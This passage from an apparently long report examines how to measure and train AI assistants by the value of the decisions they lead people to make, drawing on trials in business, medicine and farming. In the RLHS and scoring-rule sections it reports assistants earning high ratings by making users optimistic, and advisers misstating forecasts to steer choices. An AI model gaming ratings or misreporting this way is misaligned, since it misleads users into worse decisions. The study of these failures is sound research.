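Some of the advice could have been very valuable even if the average effect was small. If one person in 50 left a miserable job because of the conversation, and this raised their well-being by a full SD, the average would rise by only 0.02 SD, well within the range the trial couldn't rule out. Two or three weeks is also a short time for a career change or a repaired relationship to affect someone's sleep or mood. The trial is therefore good evidence that a single session does little for the average person's well-being within a few weeks, but much weaker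 evidence about whether people made better decisions.

The hobby chat seems unlikely to have had a lasting benefit that masked one from the advice, because well-being returned to roughly its starting level after both kinds of conversation. It remains possible, since every group had a conversation.

The assistant did slightly better when it had the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. 77.7% of people then followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it lacked that information, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher. Even so, well-being was no higher than after a chat about hobbies. The trial didn't test an assistant that remembers months of conversations, which would know much more about its user.

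### Symptoms at home

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose among five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Doctors had agreed in advance on the right action for each scenario.

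The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
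| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

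Useful information was lost at two points. Users often left out symptoms, including in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. Then, when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many users left it out of their answer. This was partly understandable, because only 34% of the conditions that came up in conversation were relevant, and users had no easy way to tell which. The models also sometimes gave inconsistent advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, which advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

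Despite these results, GPT-4o's users were more willing than the comparison group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ had also just used a chatbot but were no more willing than the comparison group, so something about GPT-4o probably raised its users' approval without helping them choose better.

Whether people chose the right action is a better guide to decision value than whether they named the right diagnosis, but a simple accuracy score treats going to hospital with a cold and staying home with a brain haemorrhage as equally bad mistakes. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Those using GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent actions than the comparison group, though this could be due to chance. If the difference is real, these chatbots may have had some decision value that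 the accuracy scores don't show. The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or be more cautious.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer who tested only on simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how much the chatbots helped people.

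### Clinicians in Kenya

A clinician should be better able than a patient to give a model the right facts and judge its answer. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this with its clinical officers, who treat most patients there and have completed three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes the officers type during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow warning that the clinician can ignore, or a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing.

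*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. The team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. All of these clinicians who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. They also seemed to learn from it, since the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

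The patients' own reports showed much less benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, and chance could explain the difference. The reviewers worked from written notes, so some of the apparent fall in errors may reflect more complete notes.

A randomised trial then made patients' health the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool from April to July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not.

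These raw rates are misleading because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the team estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Based on this trial, a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

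A modest benefit could easily justify the cost. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, so if the central estimate is right, the clinics paid about $8 in model fees per failure avoided. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about $0.15 per patient, although the team had not planned that analysis in advance. Proving a benefit of this size costs much more. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

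Expert reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians with the tool, whose odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, which is unsurprising because they never saw the tool. In a report from Michigan Public (2026), one clinical officer credits the tool with catching an infant's likely heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. She may well be right, and her account is compatible with the trial's result. A few such cases would matter greatly to the families but would barely change a failure rate measured over 14 days.

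The trial also gives unusually direct evidence of how clinicians used the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified 28% of the time. Even with a fairly old model, much of the potential value was lost in how clinicians responded to good advice.

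### Whether newer models would help more

GPT-4o's medical knowledge is well behind that of current models. OpenAI reports that o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's test of how well models handle health questions, and newer models have since scored higher than o3.

A more knowledgeable model would help most where the advice was poor, as when GPT-4o gave contradictory advice about a dangerous headache. It might also have given the Kenyan business owners fewer generic suggestions to choose from. It would do less for a clinician who disregards a correct alert, or for a patient who reads the right diagnosis and leaves it out of their answer. Symptoms that patients don't mention are partly a problem with the model, because a better assistant could ask about them, as a doctor would.

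Newer products can still give poor advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so it measured the tool's advice, not what people would do with it.

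The best evidence on people using a newer model comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. An assistant running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 modestly improved participants' accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, but the tasks took minutes and participants didn't have to carry out a plan afterwards. The trials that tracked people's profits, well-being or health all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

### Chatbots for farmers

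Three trials now under way will measure what farmers do with advice from chatbots and, in some cases, what the farmers earn. None has posted results.

The largest trial by number of villages covers 600 in Nakuru County, Kenya. Abate (2025) registered it in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* to test Farmer.Chat, an app from Digital Green. Researchers will help farmers in half of the villages install the app. Half of the villages in each group will also see a video meant to encourage new ideas, so the team can test the app and the video separately. The trial runs until March 2027. Its main outcomes are use of farming advice, knowledge and adoption of recommended practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Income, production and food security are secondary outcomes, but they will be better evidence of decision value than adoption alone.

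*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) describes a planned trial of the same app in 317 local areas with about 2,600 households. In a third of the areas, the researchers will train local farming advisers to use the app. In another third, they will also encourage the advisers to introduce it to farmers. The remaining areas will get neither. The trial will test whether a chatbot works better through people farmers already know, which the Kenyan trial doesn't address.

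The Ethiopian trial runs until January 2028 and will measure farm productivity as well as adoption. The team calculates that it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in farm revenue of about 21%. If the true rise were 10%, which most farmers would welcome, the chance would be about 25%. A finding of no significant effect on revenue would therefore be weak evidence on whether the app is worth having.

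The Nigerian trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026), will compare different kinds of advice. It will give a chatbot to 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages. In a quarter of the villages, the chatbot will recommend a fertiliser package and give a single estimate of the return. In the others, it will also explain how much the return could vary with harvests and prices. Households in some of these villages will also get a short video about risk, and households in others will play an investment game that encourages them to ask the chatbot about risk.

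Because every household gets a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. But it will record farmers' trust and satisfaction along with their fertiliser spending, yields and profit margins. Frank advice about risks might make farmers less satisfied but help them avoid an investment they can't afford to lose, and the trial could detect both effects.

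## Scoring an AI assistant on a set of test decisions

A trial of advice can take years, and developers may release several new models in that time. Between trials they can use a quicker test. People make realistic decisions before and after consulting an assistant, and the tester scores both choices by expected payoff instead of waiting to see how they turn out. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sample decisions that people really bring to the assistant, by how often they come up and how much is at stake.
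2. For each decision, write down the options, what each would pay in each situation, and what the person already knows.
3. Ask a participant in that position to choose without advice.
4. Let the participant consult the assistant.
5. Ask for the choice again.
6. Score both choices by expected payoff. The average improvement is the estimated decision value.
7. Divide by what perfect information would add, which gives the relative value. Report it for each type of user, and repeat the calculation with different payoffs.

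The first step uses stakes as well as frequency because most questions are minor. Suppose an assistant gets 900 questions about printers, each with $20 at stake, for every 100 about leases, each with $20,000 at stake. About 90% of a random sample would be printer questions, although lease questions account for 99% of the money. The tester can draw half the sample from each kind and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs.

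The user's first choice is the baseline for measuring what the advice added, and it may leave nothing to improve. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser that was always correct but, for some participants, gave no advice on two of them. The experimenters recorded whether each first choice was already one of the better options, because even correct advice adds little in that case.

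The second choice matters because people often follow advice only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then each saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one more aggressive than the other. 81% then revised their choice, typically moving about halfway towards the recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried through to people's final choices. The two groups ended up taking different amounts of risk, but with no detectable difference in expected return for that risk.

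Some people change their minds just because someone asks them again. The tester should therefore ask a random group twice with no advice in between, and subtract any improvement in that group from the advised group's improvement. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people who saw different portfolios. Stating a first choice may also make people more likely to stick with it, so another group should get the advice without first stating a choice.

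Including a group that gets no advice can also reveal when highly rated advice has little influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Neither kind of adviser had much effect, unless changes in opposite directions cancelled out, as they did among the Telangana farmers.

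### Two assistants and a thousand plans

Suppose 1,000 shop owners each plan to run a promotion. 700 of them would gain $100 each, and the other 300 would lose $200 each. Without advice, they all run it and gain an average of $10. If only the 700 ran it, the average across all 1,000 owners would be $70, so perfect advice is worth $60 per owner.

Assistant A warns 20% of the owners with bad promotions and 2% of those with good ones. Assistant B warns 80% and 15% of these groups, respectively. For now, we assume that every owner who gets a warning cancels. We also assume that 90% of the owners whose plans the assistant supports approve of its advice, compared with 50% of those it warns.

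| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad promotions cancelled | 60 | 240 |
| Good promotions cancelled | 14 | 105 |
| Losses avoided | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Gains given up | $1,400 | $10,500 |
| Decision value per owner | $10.60 | $37.50 |
| Relative value | 0.18 | 0.625 |
| Owners who approve | 87% | 76% |

A developer who went by approval would pick A, and its users would be $26.90 worse off on average than with B.

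If only half of the warned owners cancel, both decision values halve, to $5.30 and $18.75, and B is still better. But this assumes that owners with good and bad promotions are equally likely to follow the advice. If 90% of B's warned owners with good promotions cancelled and only 30% of those with bad ones did, B's decision value would be $4.95. This is the discrimination loss of the reliance framework, and the tester can find it only by recording what each person does after the advice.

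An average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose 250 of the 500 owners who are new to business have bad promotions, compared with 50 of the 500 experienced owners. If each assistant's warning rates are the same for both groups and every warned owner cancels, the decision values per owner are as follows, with relative value in brackets.

| | New owners | Experienced owners |
|---|---|---|
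| Assistant A | $19.00 (0.19) | $2.20 (0.11) |
| Assistant B | $72.50 (0.725) | $2.50 (0.125) |

Nearly all of B's advantage comes from new owners. For experienced owners, the two assistants score almost the same, and a small change in payoffs reverses their ranking. If a bad promotion cost an experienced owner $150 instead of $200, A would leave them $1.20 better off and B would leave them $1.50 worse off. For all 1,000 owners together, B stays ahead as long as a bad promotion costs more than about $51. Reporting that threshold lets readers who assume different payoffs draw their own conclusions.

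The test needs far fewer people than most trials. If separate groups consulted A and B, about 130 owners per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 270 per group if half of the warned owners ignored the warning. These numbers are small partly because the two assistants differ a lot, and partly because the tester scores each choice by the promotion's known payoff, so bad weather or a rival's sale adds no noise.

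### Finding out which choices are good

The shop example depends on someone knowing which promotions are good. In a real test, that knowledge can come from past events, an economic model or a panel of experts.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test in which language models forecast questions from Kalshi, a market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if something happens. Anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, and the market's price is a demanding baseline. The team also calculated what a person would have earned by betting $1 on whichever side of each contract looked better, given the model's forecast and the market's price. These are the results for five models on 1,367 events up to October 2025.

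| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Money back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |

The models rank differently by accuracy than by money, though most of the gaps are small enough to be chance. A clearer result is that following any of these models lost money. Someone who never bet would have kept the whole dollar, so GPT-5's forecasts had a decision value of about minus 6 cents.

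This is partly because the betting rule required a bet on every question. Suppose "yes" and "no" both cost 52 cents, including fees, and a model puts the chance of "yes" at 51%. Even the better bet, "yes", returns about 98 cents per dollar on average, so a sensible user wouldn't bet. Useful advice can look harmful if the test doesn't include doing nothing as an option.

Researchers can use an economic model to estimate outcomes that take decades to appear. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI adviser and ask how much to spend and how to invest. The team then simulated people's lives from age 22, with random changes in pay, jobs and share prices. Each year, every simulated person asked a question that someone in a similar position had written, with the numbers changed to fit, and followed GPT-5.2's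 answer exactly. The team compared the results with what the respondents said they did, the best policy according to the economic model, and GPT-5.2's advice in response to a detailed prompt from the researchers.

By the model's broad standards, the advice was better than what people were doing. A third of respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Nearly all the simulated people owned shares, and nearly all had more than $10,000 by age 30. But when someone lost their job, the advice cut their spending by about half, roughly as much as their income had fallen, even if they had enough savings to cushion the loss. The detailed prompt produced better advice on spending. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, gave results much like GPT-5.2's.

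Because the test used ordinary people's questions, it revealed differences between types of user. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), questions from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than questions from people with high literacy. For people who had never asked AI about money, the gap was nearly $100,000. Women's questions led to nearly $60,000 less than men's, partly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares when the team labelled an identical question as coming from a woman.

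These gaps in wealth don't measure decision value. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, the economic model had to assume that people value spending next year slightly more than spending this year. By ordinary standards, the advice was to save too much, so someone with $100,000 less at 60 may have made better use of the money at 40. Choukhmane and colleagues also point out that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. The South Korean employees would have got a different result, because those who changed anything went about halfway towards the advice on average.

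Experts can judge decisions that have neither a settled outcome nor a good economic model. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished mathematics, had thirty reviewers grade anonymised solutions, with separate marks for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers earned negative marks, so a system could score higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. A test of an assistant needs a similar penalty if bad advice is worse than none. But experts agree more readily about a proof than about advice on a lease, so a tester can give the same decisions to two panels that don't confer, and treat any decision they disagree on as having no known answer.

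### A precedent from weather forecasting

In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI weather models and one physics-based model to help choose the monsoon forecasts that India later sent to 38 million farmers. Researchers usually compare weather models on measures such as air pressure patterns high in the atmosphere. This team focused on the decision to plant, so they tested how well the models predicted when each area would get its first five-day spell of rain typical of the local wet season. The baseline prediction was the area's average date in past years.

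The team counted false alarms and misses separately, since a farmer who plants much too early may lose the crop. Many earlier tests began each forecast a few days before a known event, which gives a model little chance to raise a false alarm. The team instead ran forecasts from May onwards each year, as a working service would. The monsoon arrives only once a year, so the years since the models' training provided very few cases. The team therefore also tested the models on 1965 to 1978, before most of their training data began.

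Most of the models beat the baseline up to 15 days ahead, with errors about two days smaller on average, but none was best on every measure and in every region. The final choice depended on what farmers and the service needed. The team rejected FuXi, which was competitive on other measures, because in some summers it never forecast the monsoon's arrival. GraphCast's accuracy faded too soon to help with planting, and GenCast took too long to run on enough past years. Another model, FuXi-S2S, couldn't run quickly enough on current data, which left NeuralGCM and AIFS.

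The baseline was too easy to beat, though, because it left out what farmers learn by watching for rain, which Aitken and colleagues later included. The comparison also did not estimate the losses from false alarms or misses, so it measured the errors that matter to farmers without calculating a decision value.

### Why accuracy now says less about value

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the spring of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, a gap that could easily arise by chance between equally good teams. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a separate test that compares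 AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

Accuracy still separates strong bots from weak ones. A team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison scored 12 points below the professionals. But a user choosing among the best forecasters can no longer learn much from small differences in accuracy. It matters more whether the forecast adds to what the user knows and is relevant to a choice they face.

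For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site scored worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters. A bot that only repeated the price would rank near the top for accuracy on those questions, but it would not help anyone who could look up the price.

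### How the test can mislead

The tester may use payoffs that users don't share. Some shop owners might run a promotion partly to learn how, so a failure feels like losing $40. With that payoff, A leaves owners $1 better off on average, and B leaves them 90 cents worse off. To check for this problem, the tester can show participants the possible outcomes without an assistant and ask which they prefer. If many prefer an outcome that the test scores lower, the payoffs are wrong. The payoffs may also be wrong if people who clearly understand the situation keep rejecting the supposedly correct option.

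Simulated users can cause a larger error. Having a language model play the user is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the model may accept advice that people would resist. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the start of each conversation and compared its next message with the customer's real one. The simulator matched the eventual buyers closely. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made its messages less keen overall, but mostly moved the error to the buyers.

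Other simulators push back too often or for the wrong reasons. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found that real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's challenges to their views and 8.2% of its endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Whether it pushed back depended mainly on whether the assistant was right, which had little effect on real users. If simulated shop owners behaved this way, they would reject many of B's mistaken warnings, and B would look safer than it is. Two Claude models reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall.

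Training a model to imitate users doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of real conversations, as more realistic than a general model told to play a user. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks, and a version of UserLM scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people. The best general model scored 76, and the people scored about 93 when compared with one another.

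Testers can check the simulated users by giving some of the test decisions to real people and comparing how often each group changes its choices. They should compare the rates separately for correct and mistaken warnings, because the overall rates can match even when both separate rates are wrong. They need to repeat the check whenever they change the simulator.

A test can also end up with too many decisions that are easy to score. In Prophet Arena, 76% of the events were about sport, because that is what people bet on at Kalshi. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after giving other subjects more weight, but reweighting cannot add questions about leases or marriages that the market never listed. A tester can detect this problem by comparing the test decisions with a random sample of what users ask. It also helps to publish how many sampled decisions the team dropped because nobody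 could score them, and how much was at stake in those, since the result doesn't cover them.

### What approval still measures well

Users are good judges of whether they understood an answer, whether the assistant treated them with respect and whether they enjoyed the conversation. A score based on choices can miss all of this. Zhou and colleagues asked people to rate an AI customer-service agent on qualities such as efficiency, the effort it demanded and how well the conversation flowed. These ratings had little relation to the test's automatic score, which only checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the company's records. A correct answer can also be badly explained, and a shop owner can't act on a warning she doesn't understand. In First Proof's results, the best system solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers got negative marks for exposition.

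Approval is most useful for comparing versions of an assistant that lead to equally good choices. Suppose a developer rewrites B's warnings so that 65% of warned owners approve instead of 50%, and the same owners cancel as before. Overall approval rises from 76% to 81% and no one's decision gets worse, so the new wording is better. If approval had risen because B stopped warning people, the owners' choices would have changed too. Developers can also ask users more specific questions than whether they approve, such as whether the reason for a warning was clear.

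Return visits deserve some weight too, since an assistant can't help people who have stopped using it. In the shop example, each use of B is worth about three and a half times as much as each use of A. If the stakes are similar each time, A does more good in total only if people use it more than about three and a half times as often as B.

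## Training an assistant on decision results

A developer who can score people's decisions can also train an assistant on those scores. Unlike preference training, this would favour answers that lead people to higher payoffs.

The developer can train the assistant on payoffs alone. What the baker would have earned without advice doesn't depend on what the assistant tells her, so subtracting this baseline from the reward doesn't change which answer scores highest. The developer needs the baseline only to test whether the finished assistant is better than no assistant.

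### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ratings but collects them after the consequences are known. Someone who rates advice right after a conversation has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice affects that guess. An assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by making the user more optimistic, even if she then makes a worse choice.

The team defines a foresight value, which an early rating reflects, and a hindsight value, which it would be better to reward:

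foresight value = E over s from b(s | z) of U(s, z)

hindsight value = E over s from w(s) of U(s, z)

The true situation is s, the user's state of mind after the conversation is z, and U(s, z) is her expected payoff from acting on z in situation s. Her own beliefs are b, and w holds the probabilities from a separate "world model" that is never given the conversation. The conversation affects what she does in both formulas, but affects how she judges the result only in the foresight value.

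Suppose praise convinces the baker that the street has a 90% chance of being busy, when the true chance is 50%. If she signs, the foresight value is 0.9 × $60,000 − 0.1 × $40,000, or $50,000. With an accurate world model, the hindsight value is $10,000.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. An assistant talked to a simulated customer, who bought one of three products or nothing. A larger language model, called the world model, then simulated the result, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. After seeing the results, the simulated customer compared two such episodes and said which service was better. Liang and colleagues then used these comparisons for ordinary preference training.

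The assistant could see each product's price and features, while the customer had to ask. The payoff was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What the assistant was trained on | Satisfaction right after the conversation | Average payoff |
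|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, larger world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The team then recruited 200 people to shop with pre-generated answers from two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether their purchase met their requirement.

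| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Early ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better assistant. Customers who used the other assistant did worse on average than if they had all bought nothing. The study had no group that shopped without an assistant, so 0.43 is a payoff, not a decision value.

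### What the simulation leaves untested

The consequences in this shop were unusually easy to simulate because the world model only had to check a product against a requirement. The outcome of signing a lease would be harder to simulate because it depends on next year's trade. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

They also argue that errors in the world model do little harm, because the assistant can't influence them by talking to the user. That removes a reason to mislead her, but the errors can still cause training to reward bad advice. If the world model predicts that every new bakery will thrive, training will favour telling everyone to sign.

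Simulated people are another weak point. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, a 2026 paper on simulated learners, found that language models playing students with a misconception barely responded to the content of the feedback. They tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again, even when the feedback addressed a different mistake. If simulated customers corrected themselves in the same way, misleading advice would look harmless.

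A model's guesses about consequences may also add little to what it already knows. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents chose the right action 8 to 11 percentage points more often when they saw the true next observation, but the paper reports a null result for observations they had simulated themselves. Those agents were choosing their own actions, not rating advice, but the result is a reason to check simulated consequences against real ones.

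Neither *RLHS* nor Liang's follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, trained an assistant on ratings from people who had lived with the consequences of its advice.

### Real ratings, records and test decisions

A developer could instead ask real users for a rating months later, measure what happened to them, or compute rewards from test decisions whose payoffs are known.

| | Delayed ratings | Measured outcomes | Test decisions |
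|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Weeks to years | Weeks to years | Hours or days |
| Noise | Luck, memory and mood | Luck and errors in records | Mostly errors in the assumed payoffs |
| Missing outcomes | Users who don't reply, options nobody took | Unrecorded results, options nobody took | Decisions nobody can score |
| Privacy | Stored conversations and contact details | Conversations linked to bank or health records | Few personal data, if participants play a role |
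| Who sets the payoffs | The user, when rating | Whoever chooses what to record | The tester |

Suppose a street has a 70% chance of being busy and the assistant recommends signing. The expected payoff is $30,000, but a reward based on the result would penalise this advice three times in ten. In a test decision, this advice earns the same $30,000 reward every time, so training needs far fewer test decisions than real results.

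Missing outcomes can do more damage than noise because they can make the wrong advice score higher however much data the developer collects. Suppose 20 of 100 bakers have plans worth $50,000 each on average, and the other 80 have plans worth $10,000. Recommending all of them produces $1.8 million, or $18,000 per opened shop. Recommending only the best 20 produces $1 million, or $50,000 per opened shop. If the developer has records only for shops that opened and rewards their average profit, training will make the assistant far too cautious. Counting each baker who didn't sign as a payoff of zero fixes this example, because zero is what she earned.

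Delayed ratings let users judge results by what matters to them, but a user may not know what she missed. In the shopping study, people who had bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalise an assistant for talking them out of a good purchase. Financial records leave out harms such as lost weekends.

Test decisions avoid most of the delay, but the tester can get the payoffs wrong. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) shows that scoring people by a different rule from the one they faced leads researchers to misjudge their choices. A developer who trains on those scores builds the same error into the assistant. It seems sensible to train mostly on test decisions and check the payoffs against a smaller set of real outcomes.

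### Training models to make coherent choices

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) trains the model itself to make decisions. The researchers asked six small models for the probability of an event, then gave them the same evidence with the costs of each error and asked for a choice. In one case, a university could offer support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so the model should have recommended support whenever it estimated the chance of dropping out at more than 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

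Before training, the models contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions when they answered without written reasoning. Their probabilities also shifted when the costs were shown, although the evidence hadn't changed. The team then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the choice it implied. After training, three of the larger models, using written reasoning, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. They did worse when the costs were presented in a form not used in training.

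The team also withheld one or both costs in half of the cases. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11 to 43% of the time. After training, they did so at least 85% of the time. Such training could help an assistant notice that it needs to ask the baker what a failed expansion would cost her.

But a coherent model can still give bad advice. If the baker's expansion has a 30% chance of success and the model estimates 60%, recommending expansion is coherent, but following that advice loses her $12,000 on average. Yamin and colleagues chose to train on the models' own probabilities rather than on actual outcomes, and no person received any advice. Decision value also depends on whether the probability is right, whether the payoffs are the user's own, and what she does with the answer.

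### Why rewarding accurate predictions can spoil the recommendation

Rewarding an assistant for accurate predictions lets it earn credit for a good forecast even if the shop fails, which might seem fairer than rewarding the results themselves. This works for rain, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but it can fail for advice, because the recommendation determines which prediction can be checked.

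*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows how an adviser rewarded for accuracy comes to prefer predictable options. Suppose the baker can choose a site with an even chance of making $60,000 or losing $40,000, or a site that will certainly lose $5,000. The adviser is graded with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The score is twice the probability given to the actual result, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible results. An honest forecast for the first site gets 2 × 0.5 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, whatever happens. An honest forecast for the second gets 2 − 1, or 1. The adviser therefore gets a higher score by recommending the site that is certain to lose money.

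Advisers can also profit because nobody sees the results of rejected options, as Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts put the chance of profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only one-third. The company pays experts for improving the forecast for whichever option it picks.

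If the expert tells the truth, the company picks wind. The expert gets no reward because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and never tests the false claim about wind. The expert's expected reward for correcting the solar forecast is 2/9.

One remedy is to take every option some of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that honest predictions for all options are the expert's single best choice only if each option has some chance of being picked, with the reward divided by that chance. The reward for an option picked one time in 20 is multiplied by 20, so the expert can't gain by keeping that option from being picked. But the decision-maker must sometimes act against good advice. If expanding would lose the baker $28,000 on average, doing it one time in 20 costs her an average of $1,400 per decision. Sometimes taking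 a worse option may be tolerable when choosing a shop's window display, but few people would accept it for a lease.

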